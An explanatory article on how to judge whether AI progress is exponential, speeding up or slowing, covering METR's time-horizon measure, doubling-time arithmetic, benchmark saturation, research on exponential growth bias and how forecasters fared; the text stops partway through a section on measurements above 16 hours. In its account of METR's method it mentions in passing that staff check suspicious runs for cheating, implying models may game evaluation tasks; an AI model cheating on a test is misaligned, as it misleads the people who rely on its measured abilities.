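# Is AI progress exponential? How to judge whether the pace is steady, speeding up or slowing

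## What it means for AI progress to be exponential or accelerating

People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) often call its progress exponential. In mathematics, a quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Whether AI progress fits that definition, and whether its pace is steady, rising or falling, depends on what one measures and how one reads the resulting curve. The best-known curve comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that the length of the software tasks the best models could complete had doubled about every seven months for six years.

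### Models, training and tests

Most of the systems discussed here are language models, which take in text and produce text, including computer code. Image generators produce pictures from a written description. Both are neural networks, which consist of many simple, connected calculating units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections to improve the outputs.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of training. In pretraining, developers run a huge collection of text or images through the network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A language model is trained at this stage to predict the next piece of text. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen,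 so lower is better.

Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, and the training process rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The method especially suits mathematics and programming, because a computer can check the answers. Developers have used it to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length in written steps before answering. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024, and all major general-purpose models now go through such training, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

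How to read a trend depends on which training stages it covers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A curve of loss therefore leaves out whatever reasoning training adds, while a curve of finished models' test results combines the effects of pretraining and reasoning training.

Those results come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers who want a trend usually plot the frontier, the best performance any model has reached by a given date, so the line can rise or stay flat but cannot fall.

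Benchmarks also saturate as models improve. A percentage score cannot exceed 100, and long before reaching that limit, the leading models may score so similarly that the test no longer tells them apart. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated only if the top models' scores are statistically alike and near the highest level the test allows. If the scores are alike but well below that level, the benchmark has merely stagnated, and a new kind of model may separate them again.

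Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation on 60 benchmarks by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the statistical error of that gap. On 29 of the 60, the gap was smaller than about six-tenths of the error, which they class as high or very high saturation. That count depends on assumptions about the error, and because the method treats the best score so far as the ceiling, a hard test on which every model does equally badly can also rank as highly saturated. Even so, a flat line on an old benchmark may mean only that the benchmark has no room left for higher scores.

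METR's time horizon was meant to avoid the 100 per cent limit on benchmark scores. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. The time horizon has no upper bound in principle, but the tasks used to measure it only go up to a certain length. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* described METR's task set as nearly saturated. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, reported that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

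### Five kinds of growth

In the formulas below, y is the quantity, y₀ is its starting value and t is the time elapsed. On a linear axis, equal differences take up equal space, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 9 to 10. On a logarithmic axis, equal multiples take up equal space, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100.

| Growth | Formula | On a linear axis | On a logarithmic axis |
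|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = y₀ + at | Straight line | Rises ever more gently |
| Exponential | y = y₀ · 2^(t/T) | Curves upward | Straight line |
| Superexponential (one example) | y = y₀ · 2^(t/T + ct²), with c above 0 | Curves upward | Curves upward |
| Hyperbolic | y = C / (s − t) | Shoots up towards a vertical line at date s | Also shoots up towards a vertical line at s |
| Logistic | y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))) | S-shape, steepest at date m | Nearly straight, then bends over and goes flat at L |

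On a linear axis, every curve here except the straight line bends upward at first, so readers cannot tell them apart by eye. On a logarithmic axis, a straight line means exponential growth, an upward bend means growth is faster than exponential, and a downward bend means it is slower than exponential.

Growth is superexponential when its doubling time keeps shrinking. Hyperbolic growth is an extreme case, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit in before a finite date. The same happens when doubling times shrink much more slowly. If the first doubling takes 200 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 days. No real quantity becomes infinite, so any trend that fits such a curve must break from it before that date.

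The logistic curve is the easiest to mistake for an exponential, because the two look alike at first. Its proportional growth rate is k(1 − y/L), where y is the quantity, L is its ceiling and k is the growth rate when y is close to zero. When the quantity reaches a tenth of the ceiling, the rate has dropped by only a tenth, which noisy data will easily hide. At the midpoint, the rate has halved. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to the same time-horizon data that METR reads as exponential, and the curve's midpoint fell in June 2025.

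### The arithmetic of doubling

A constant doubling time, T, describes the pace of exponential growth. The quantity follows y = y₀ · 2^(t/T), so with T in days it grows by a factor of 2^(365/T) in a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times for the frontier time horizon: 196 days for the trend since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These periods overlap, so the figures do not describe three successive phases.

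| Doubling time | Doublings a year | Yearly factor | A one-hour horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 1.9 | 3.6 | 13 hours |
| 131 days | 2.8 | 6.9 | 48 hours |
| 89 days | 4.1 | 17 | 294 hours |

Shortening the doubling time from 196 to 89 days gives slightly more than twice as many doublings per year, but after two years the faster path is 22 times as high as the slower one. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the frontier horizon for the end of that year, starting from about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, while an 89-day doubling time implied about 86. Cotra chose 24 hours, a small allowance for a possible speed-up. By early March, a model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, which made that forecast look much too low.

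An error in the level of a curve affects a forecast less than an error in its doubling time. METR noted in its original work that if all its time horizons were wrong by a factor of ten, the predicted arrival of any given ability would shift by only about two years. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at seven months each. An error in the doubling time compounds for as long as the forecast runs.

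The formula can also be used to find the doubling time from two measurements. If y₁ and y₂ are taken a time D apart, the doubling time is D / log₂(y₂/y₁). Claude Opus 4.6, the model that upset Cotra's forecast, came out two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. A rise from five hours to 12 in that time implies doubling about every two months. But the 95% confidence interval for the newer model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which gives doubling times from about three weeks to two and a half years, so a pair of releases provides very little information about the pace.

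### Two meanings of "accelerating"

A quantity that grows exponentially at a steady rate gains more every year, because each gain is proportional to its current size. Its growth rate stays the same. Someone who asks "Is AI progress still accelerating?" may therefore want to know whether the yearly gains are growing or whether the doubling time is shrinking. The table shows three imaginary time horizons, each starting at one hour.

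| Case | Hours after 1, 2 and 3 years | Hours gained each year | Doubling time each year (days) | Gains growing? | Doubling time shrinking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 3.6, 13, 48 | 2.6, 9.6, 35 | 196, 196, 196 | Yes | No |
| Slowing | 6.9, 25, 50 | 5.9, 18, 25 | 131, 196, 365 | Yes | No, it lengthens |
| Speeding up | 3.6, 25, 430 | 2.6, 21, 405 | 196, 131, 89 | Yes | Yes |

In the steady case, yearly gains grow from 2.6 to 9.6 to 35 hours, while the doubling time stays at 196 days. A reader who looks at the gains could conclude that progress is accelerating, and one who looks at the doubling time could conclude that it isn't. No further measurement would settle their disagreement, because both are reading the same data correctly. In the slowing case, the gains still grow every year although the doubling time nearly triples, so someone who watches only the gains will keep reporting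 acceleration well into a slowdown. Because the gains grow in all three rows and only the doubling time distinguishes them, "speeding up" is best kept for a doubling time that gets shorter.

Careful uses of "accelerating" generally mean that the growth rate is rising. The AI company Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". To meet it, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and automation of that research must be a plausible cause. If progress were measured in hours of time horizon, any steady exponential would meet the speed condition after a single doubling. The threshold is therefore useful only on a scale, such as a logarithmic one, where steady exponential growth is a straight line.

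In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined figures that OpenAI had published for its own models. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times faster. Pretraining loss is already a logarithm, so this too is a change in slope rather than the growing increments of a steady exponential.

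A trend break is a change of slope at a particular date. It differs from a one-off jump, which leaves the curve higher but no steeper, and from superexponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. If the doubling time fell from 196 days to 89 at some point in 2024 and has stayed there, then progress sped up in 2024 and has been steady at the faster rate since. In that case, it is true both that AI progress has accelerated and that it is not accelerating now.

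### Fast, exponential and speeding up

Much public argument conflates claims about the speed of AI progress, its acceleration and the shape of its curve, though each needs different evidence. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox's explainer for policymakers, usefully separates the speed of progress from its apparent acceleration since 2024, and the shape of the curve should be considered separately too.

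To call progress fast is to judge the amount of change against a human standard, and two well-measured points can support that judgement. According to Fox, the best models in 2023 could do software tasks that take a person a few minutes, and by early 2026 they could do tasks that take a person eight hours or more. That is fast regardless of the shape of the curve between the two dates.

Calling progress exponential requires a series of measurements that lie near a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Exponential growth can be slow; savings at 2% annual interest take 35 years to double. The claim must also specify what is growing, because spending and computing power can rise exponentially while AI capabilities do not. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that if effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) keeps growing exponentially, capabilities could grow linearly, exponentially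 or anywhere in between.

Progress is speeding up if its growth rate is rising. Showing this takes more data than showing that progress is fast or exponential, because each period compared needs enough data points to estimate its own growth rate. A reader can therefore be confident that progress is fast, fairly confident that it has been roughly exponential, and quite unsure whether the doubling time has shortened in the past year.

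Judging the pace starts with correcting the first impressions that come from living through the growth. The next steps are to choose a measure that still has room to rise, test which curve fits it, explain any break in the trend, and check the benchmark trend against real work. The last steps are to ask what would justify expecting a stall and, given the answer, how often major new models are likely to appear.

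## Why growth is hard to judge while living through it

People who use AI every week judge its pace from what they see, and they can be wrong in either direction. Steady exponential growth can feel like a sudden take-off, and a large improvement can pass unnoticed. These errors come partly from the nature of exponentials and human intuition about them, and partly from how people come across new AI models.

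### Why an exponential has no bend

A chart of exponential growth seems to have a bend, with a long flat stretch before it and a steep climb after it. The position of that bend depends only on where the chart stops. Take the curve y = y₀ · 2^(t/T), where T is the doubling time, and move along it by s days:

y₀ · 2^((t + s)/T) = 2^(s/T) · y₀ · 2^(t/T)

Shifting an exponential curve by s days multiplies it by a constant. A new chart covering the same length of time, drawn s days later and rescaled so that the latest value touches the top, therefore looks exactly the same. The curve is at half its final height one doubling time before the end, an eighth three doublings before, and about 3% five doublings before.

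At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, a quantity grows eightfold in about 19 months. On a chart with a linear axis, it therefore appears to have stayed low until a year or two ago and then shot up. The chart would look this way whether it was drawn in 2022 or 2026, so its shape doesn't show that progress has just taken off.

Each doubling adds about as much as all earlier growth combined. A quantity that grows from 1 to 1,024 by repeated doubling gains 511 in its first nine doublings and 512 in its tenth. So even when growth is steady, every doubling makes it feel as if more has happened lately than in the whole earlier history of the field.

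Exponential growth is easy to dismiss before it gets steep. In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, Kucharski imagines filling Wembley Stadium with a drop of water that doubles in size every minute. The stadium is full after 46 minutes, but five minutes earlier it is only about 3% full.

Unlike exponential curves, logistic curves, hyperbolic curves and trends with a break have a particular date that stands out mathematically. The claim that AI has only now reached the steep part requires evidence that progress follows a curve of this kind.

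### Experiments on exponential growth bias

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate compounding by projecting it too nearly in a straight line. In the first known experiment on it, published in 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people the first few values of a growing series, as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to extrapolate by intuition. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, a 1977 follow-up by Timmers and Wagenaar, reports that most participants in the 1975 experiment extrapolated as if the exponent were about a fifth of its true size when they saw numbers, and about a twenty-fifth when they saw a graph.

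The series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 reaches 22,026 five steps later. Someone who used only a fifth of the exponent to project from 148 would predict about 400, and someone who used a twenty-fifth would predict about 180. A person who uses a fifth of the exponent behaves as if the doubling time were five times as long as it is, so if the true doubling time were 196 days, they would expect the next doubling to take about 2.7 years.

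Most of these participants multiplied by the same factor at each step when they extrapolated year by year, but the factor was too small (Wagenaar and Timmers, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*). A forecast can therefore curve upward and still underestimate exponential growth.

The bias is also correlated with real financial choices. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) used surveys from the 1970s and 1980s that asked people how much they would repay in total on a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. Someone who answers $1,100 may well say 10%. The true rate is about 18% a year, because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only for the first month and less after each payment. Households that underestimated the rate more also borrowed more and saved less, even after the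 researchers controlled for many other household characteristics. This correlation does not prove that the bias caused the borrowing.

Covid-19 let researchers study the bias while people were living through exponential growth. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans how many cases the country had had on each of the past five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). Participants underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average, even though it had already happened. Their estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two.

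Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, asked 459 students at Swiss universities about a made-up epidemic with 974 cases. They told some students that cases were growing by 26% a day and asked how many there would be after 30 days. The median answer was 15,000, but the correct answer is about a million. Adding 26% of the original 974 cases each day, without compounding, gives about 8,600, so the median answer was much closer to the result of linear growth than to the correct one.

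Knowing about the bias did little to prevent it. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, report that 83% of the students who saw growth rates thought most other participants had guessed too low, yet 90% of that group guessed too low themselves. Levy and Tasoff (2017), in *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence*, found that people were overconfident in their ability to answer such questions, with or without a spreadsheet.

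### How readers misread logarithmic charts

A logarithmic axis makes exponential growth easier to judge only for readers who know what the axis shows. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 2,074 US residents to see a chart of Covid-19 deaths with either a linear or a logarithmic axis, and asked them in which of two successive six-day periods deaths had increased more.

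The study's regression implies that about 84% of people shown the linear chart answered correctly, against 41% of those shown the logarithmic one. On a similar question about an invented infection, the shares were about 92% and 10%. The logarithmic group did worse than chance on both questions, so its members were not merely confused. On a logarithmic axis, a period with more deaths can appear as a smaller rise, and many readers evidently mistook the height of the rise for the number of deaths.

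Despite this misreading, people with the logarithmic chart predicted more deaths for the following week than people with the linear chart. Their predictions were also less accurate. Romano and colleagues suggest that the flattening curve may have looked like a peak, with many deaths now and an end in sight, but they did not test that explanation.

Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) reported more favourable results for logarithmic charts in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*. They showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of an invented epidemic and asked them to estimate the number of cases on day 30. For the slowest epidemic, which grew by 31% a day on average, estimates were about right with a logarithmic axis and clearly too low with a linear one. For the fastest epidemics, the logarithmic chart was no better than a linear chart whose axis was scaled to fit the data.

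The two studies differ in ways that could explain their disagreement. Hutzler and colleagues briefed their volunteers on logarithmic scales and then asked them to continue a line. Romano and colleagues gave no briefing and asked about gains, which a logarithmic axis hides. For charts of AI progress, it makes sense to judge the growth rate on a logarithmic axis and the amount added on a linear one.

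### What reduced the bias

Schonger and Sele got much better answers by describing the same growth differently. When they replaced "grows by 26% a day" with "doubles every 3 days", the median answer rose from 15,000 cases to 256,000. When they asked how long the country would take to reach a million cases, the median answer was 30 days, which is correct. Only 21% of students who had the doubling time overestimated how long it would take.

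The same change of question helps with AI. Suppose the time horizon (the length of task that a model completes half the time) is 12 hours, and two people disagree about whether it doubles every 196 days or every 89. Their rates imply horizons of about 160 hours and about 3,500 hours in two years, which are both hard to picture. It is easier to picture the horizon reaching a 40-hour working week in about 11 months or in about five.

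Breaking the forecast into steps also helped. In one study, Lammers and colleagues told all participants that US cases were doubling every three days and asked them to estimate the number 15 days ahead. Those who first estimated each three-day step gave final estimates 173% higher than those who estimated only the final number. In another study, a three-sentence warning about the bias reduced it but did not eliminate it.

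Timmers and Wagenaar showed 35 students growth as an inverted series of falling numbers, just as population growth can be expressed as square miles per person. The typical student now accounted for more than half of the exponent, and the best quarter of students extrapolated correctly. The price of a fixed level of AI performance is also a series of this kind, because it falls as the technology improves.

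Seeing more data did not improve people's estimates of growth. Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 students the same stretch of a curve as three, five or seven numbers. Estimates from three numbers were about three times as high as estimates from seven, which made them more accurate. People seem to judge growth by the differences between successive numbers, and those differences are smaller when there are more numbers. But the students who saw fewer numbers were no more sensitive to the growth rate, only more willing to give a large estimate.

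### Why impressions of AI mislead

Developers release new models often, so AI users are in the position of the students who saw seven numbers. If the time horizon doubles every 196 days and a new model arrives every two months, each model's horizon is about 24% longer than the last, a change a user could easily miss. Over four years, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 175. Nobody in these experiments was judging AI, so the parallel is only a plausible guess.

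Two successive versions of an image generator, given the same description, often produce pictures that differ mainly in lighting or texture, and people may disagree about which is better. The change is much easier to see between pictures from 2022 and 2026, because the older ones often have hands with too many fingers and shop signs covered in scribbles that only resemble letters. Text has changed at least as much. In 2019 a leading language model, OpenAI's GPT-2, tended to lose track of its subject within a few paragraphs, and by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics.

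Comparing old and new AI outputs corrects the impression that little has changed, but it doesn't show whether the pace is changing. That requires outputs from at least three evenly spaced dates. Saving old outputs is also better than relying on memory, since participants in the first study by Lammers and colleagues misjudged numbers from the same week. Even with saved outputs, no one can say that one picture is twice as good as another, so a row of pictures cannot show that growth is exponential.

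People can also miss improvement because they use AI only for everyday questions. Someone who uses a chatbot to reword emails and look up facts may have had good answers for years. Newer models cannot do much better at those tasks, so the user sees no progress, just as scores on a saturated benchmark stop rising. The user is right that progress on those tasks has levelled off, but cannot judge from them whether models have improved at harder ones.

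A striking demonstration misleads in the opposite direction, because it shows what a model did once, on a task that someone chose. METR's task set had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably. A demonstration could have used any of the 14, including the ten that the model did not solve reliably.

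The choice of task also affects how capable AI seems. By early 2026, AI agents had written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run), each of which would take a person weeks or months. Those tasks were unusually well specified, though, and on METR's ordinary software tasks the estimated time horizon was then about 12 hours.

### How informed forecasters did

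In 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher known for work on the game-playing systems AlphaGo and MuZero, published an essay called *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. According to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*, he likened talk of an AI bubble to the way politicians and journalists in early 2020 treated a pandemic as a remote possibility long after the trend in cases had made it obvious. He cited METR's time horizons and a second set of evaluations as signs that AI was still improving exponentially.

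The comparison with epidemics is a good reason to distrust the feeling that nothing much is happening, but a weaker reason to expect the trend to continue. Epidemics stop growing exponentially when people change their behaviour or become immune, and an observer who understood the early curve perfectly would still have needed to know about those limits to predict the slowdown. In the year after the essay, the trend continued, as Schrittwieser had expected.

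Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The forecast failed even though it was explicitly exponential. Within weeks, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. This was very uncertain and still below the forecast range, but ten months remained. Even at the old rate of one doubling every 196 days, 12 hours would have grown to about 35 by December. Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

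The broadest review is Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which scored forecasts made over the previous 18 months, including Todd's own. The table gives its main comparisons.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
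| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves an important open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | Hundreds solved by October 2026 |

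Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated the outcomes most, along with the general public. AI experts came closer but were still too low. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months usually took between six and 18. But most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

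### Whether the bias explains the low forecasts

If exponential growth bias were the main cause of this record, forecasts of fast-growing quantities should all have been too low. Some were too high, so the bias does not seem to be the main cause. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports errors in both directions from a survey of forecasts for 2025. Respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in software, and the best model reached 81%. The same people underestimated the revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

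Lifland and Kokotajlo were mainly checking their own scenario, *AI 2027*, which described very rapid progress towards superintelligence. They found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted, and raised that estimate to about 75% in July 2026. Although the scenario overestimated the pace, Todd still counts it among the most accurate forecasts.

Todd gives two reasons for the low numbers in Todd's own early forecasts. One is close to the bias. Todd had not fully appreciated that on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%, and so expected scores to climb too slowly. (The rule works only for low scores, since a score of 60% cannot double.)

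The other reason is that it's hard to know whether a recent change in the trend will last. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue, so Todd often forecast a point halfway between the faster and slower trends. That was a reasonable hedge, but it led to large errors. Suppose the time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every 196 days on the slower trend or every 89 days on the faster one. A forecaster who averages the two growth rates will predict a horizon of 62 hours after two years, but if the faster trend holds, it will be 294 hours. The forecast is too low by a factor of nearly five, even with no bias or arithmetic mistake. Cotra's miss looks similar, because the forecast allowed for only a small speed-up over the long-run trend.

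Todd also expected a wider gap in mathematics between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new. This mistake was about what a benchmark measures, and a better feel for exponentials would not have corrected it.

The forecasts in Todd's review are also not independent of one another. Nearly all of them cover the same 18 months, so most could have been too low just because the faster pace unexpectedly continued. The record is strong evidence that AI progressed faster than expected in that period, but much weaker evidence of a lasting flaw in how people forecast it.

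Company leaders' optimism doesn't settle the question either. They see models before release, which should make their forecasts more accurate, but they also benefit from excitement about their products, which may make their forecasts too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four of five settled predictions as misses, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Such lists can exaggerate the problem, though. This one collects the loudest predictions, which are more likely than most to be extreme.

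Kucharski recommends writing predictions down, because people forget how badly they underestimated growth. For AI, it also helps to record the assumed doubling time. If a forecast turns out too low even though the doubling time was right, the forecaster misjudged the compounding. If the doubling time was wrong, the arithmetic may have been fine, and the forecaster needs better evidence about the pace. Adding a standard upward correction to every forecast would treat both errors as the same, and would have made the SWE-bench forecast worse.

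## Choosing what to measure

Two charts of the same models can suggest very different kinds of growth, because the shape of a curve depends on its units. METR's time horizon, measured in hours of human work, has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

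The choice of measure can also affect whether progress seems to have sped up. Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in four measures and found strong evidence of it in three, but not in the fourth.

### What "twice as capable" would mean

"Twice as much" makes sense only on a scale whose zero means none of the thing being measured. Zero on the Celsius scale is just the freezing point of water, so a day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C. Measured from absolute zero, it is about 3.5% hotter. Celsius degrees are all the same size, though, so we can still use them to compare how much two days warmed up. Finishing positions in a race don't allow even that kind of comparison, because they give the order of the runners but not the gaps between them.

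Different claims about AI progress require different kinds of scale. A scale that only ranks models is enough to show that they are still improving. We can 't show that improvement has sped up unless a point gained this year represents the same improvement as a point gained three years ago. Showing that capability grows exponentially also requires a true zero, because exponential growth means multiplying by the same factor in each period, and ratios between scores are meaningful only if the scale has a true zero.

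No measure of AI has a true zero for general capability. Some measures count things that do have a true zero, such as correct answers or hours of human work, and those quantities can grow exponentially.

### Percentage scores

The same change in a score can look large or small depending on whether one counts correct answers or mistakes. A model that goes from 10% to 20% has doubled its correct answers but cut its mistakes by only a ninth. Going from 98% to 99% halves a model's mistakes, though it adds only about 1% more correct answers. For a task where one mistake ruins the result, this second improvement may be more valuable.

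The ceiling on a percentage score can also be lower than 100%. If 2% of a test's tasks are broken, no model will score above 98%. METR points out in a note on the limits of time horizons that nobody could use such a test to find out which tasks a model does with 99% reliability. A percentage score is still good for comparing two models that both score somewhere in the middle, but it is poor for following a trend over many years.

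### Human preference ratings

Image generators have no correct answers to count, so people often rate them by preference. A voter sees two pictures made from the same description, without knowing which model made which, and picks the better one. A statistical model then turns many such votes into a rating for each generator, much as chess federations rate players. On the usual scale, the chance that people prefer model A's picture to model B's is

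P = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

where A and B are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points means that A wins 64% of the time, and every 120 points doubles the odds of winning. If the best rating rises by 120 points a year, the chart shows a straight line, while the odds of beating any fixed older model grow exponentially.

These ratings measure how consistently people prefer one picture, not how much better it is. Suppose a new model stops drawing hands with six fingers, and 95% of voters prefer it to the old one, which gives it a lead of about 510 points. If a later model only makes pictures slightly sharper, but 95% of voters notice and prefer it, it gains another 510. A much larger change in style that splits voters 55 to 45 adds only 35 points.

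Ratings also depend on what voters ask for. If most voters request portraits, which every leading model draws well, a model that learns to label complicated diagrams correctly may barely rise in the ratings. Flat ratings can therefore mean that the models have stopped improving or that voters can no longer see the improvement.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is expressed in hours of human work instead of a percentage. The January 2026 version, Time Horizon 1.1, uses 228 tasks: 66 very short software actions, 157 longer tasks from the HCAST collection, and five research engineering problems from RE-Bench. The shortest takes a person about a second and the longest up to 30 hours. Nearly all involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the results.

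METR first measures how long tasks take people. It hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two hours and 20 minutes. METR estimates that using ordinary averages would make the task times about 25% longer.

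Next, METR connects the model to software that lets it use tools and runs it on every task, usually six to eight times. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and staff check suspicious runs for cheating. The time the AI takes does not count and is usually much shorter than the human time, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works on its own for 12 hours.

METR then fits a curve that relates success to task length. With t for the length of the task, h for the model's time horizon and β for the steepness of the curve, the chance of success is

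p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

This is a logistic curve if the horizontal axis shows the logarithm of t. A computer finds the h and β that best match the results, giving each task less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks.

The last step is to read off the horizon. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. For a model with a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, the chance of success is 60% on a six-hour task and 40% on a 24-hour one. It reaches 80% only on tasks of about 1.2 hours or less. When the curve is this shallow, a small change in success rates changes the horizon a lot.

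A 50% chance of success mostly reflects differences between tasks, not luck from one attempt to the next. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded at roughly a third of the tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The curve compares whole tasks of different lengths, so it does not show when during a long task a model is likely to fail. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) tested the assumption needed to read it that way in a controlled experiment and found that it did not hold.

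### How new tasks changed the trend

METR's January update added 73 tasks and removed 15, which expanded the set from 170 to 228. It also changed the doubling times. The ranges in the table are METR's published 95% intervals.

| Period | Original 170 tasks | January 2026, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
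| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figure for the whole period hardly moved, partly because METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models and kept the old values for those from before 2023. The more recent trends became steeper because the estimates for earlier models fell and those for later models rose. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR also switched to different software for running the tests, but found that this explained little of the change.

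The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth when METR revised its set of tasks, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The intervals for the two versions overlap, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks and the two versions share 155. The 89-day figure, which people most often use to argue that progress has sped up, has no published interval.

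Long tasks matter most for measuring recent models, but their lengths are the least certain. The January set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR timed people on only five of them. The other 26 lengths are estimates. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that METR's data listed the easy version of one task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

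In a research note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) compared estimates of task length with the times people actually took. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the actual time. The longest estimates in a noisy set are more likely to be too long than too short, so time horizons near the top of the range are probably somewhat overstated.

If every task length were wrong by the same factor, the doubling time would stay the same, but errors that grow with length would change it. The horizon rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in just under a year, doubling about every 97 days. If the one-hour figure is right but the 12-hour figure should be six hours, the doubling time was about 134 days. METR acknowledges in its note on limitations that a consistent error in the long tasks could distort estimates of how much progress accelerated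 in 2025.

In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to include the uncertainty in human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3. With the available data, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which could have changed the doubling time.

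### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data, lists the model at about 17.4 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55.1 hours.

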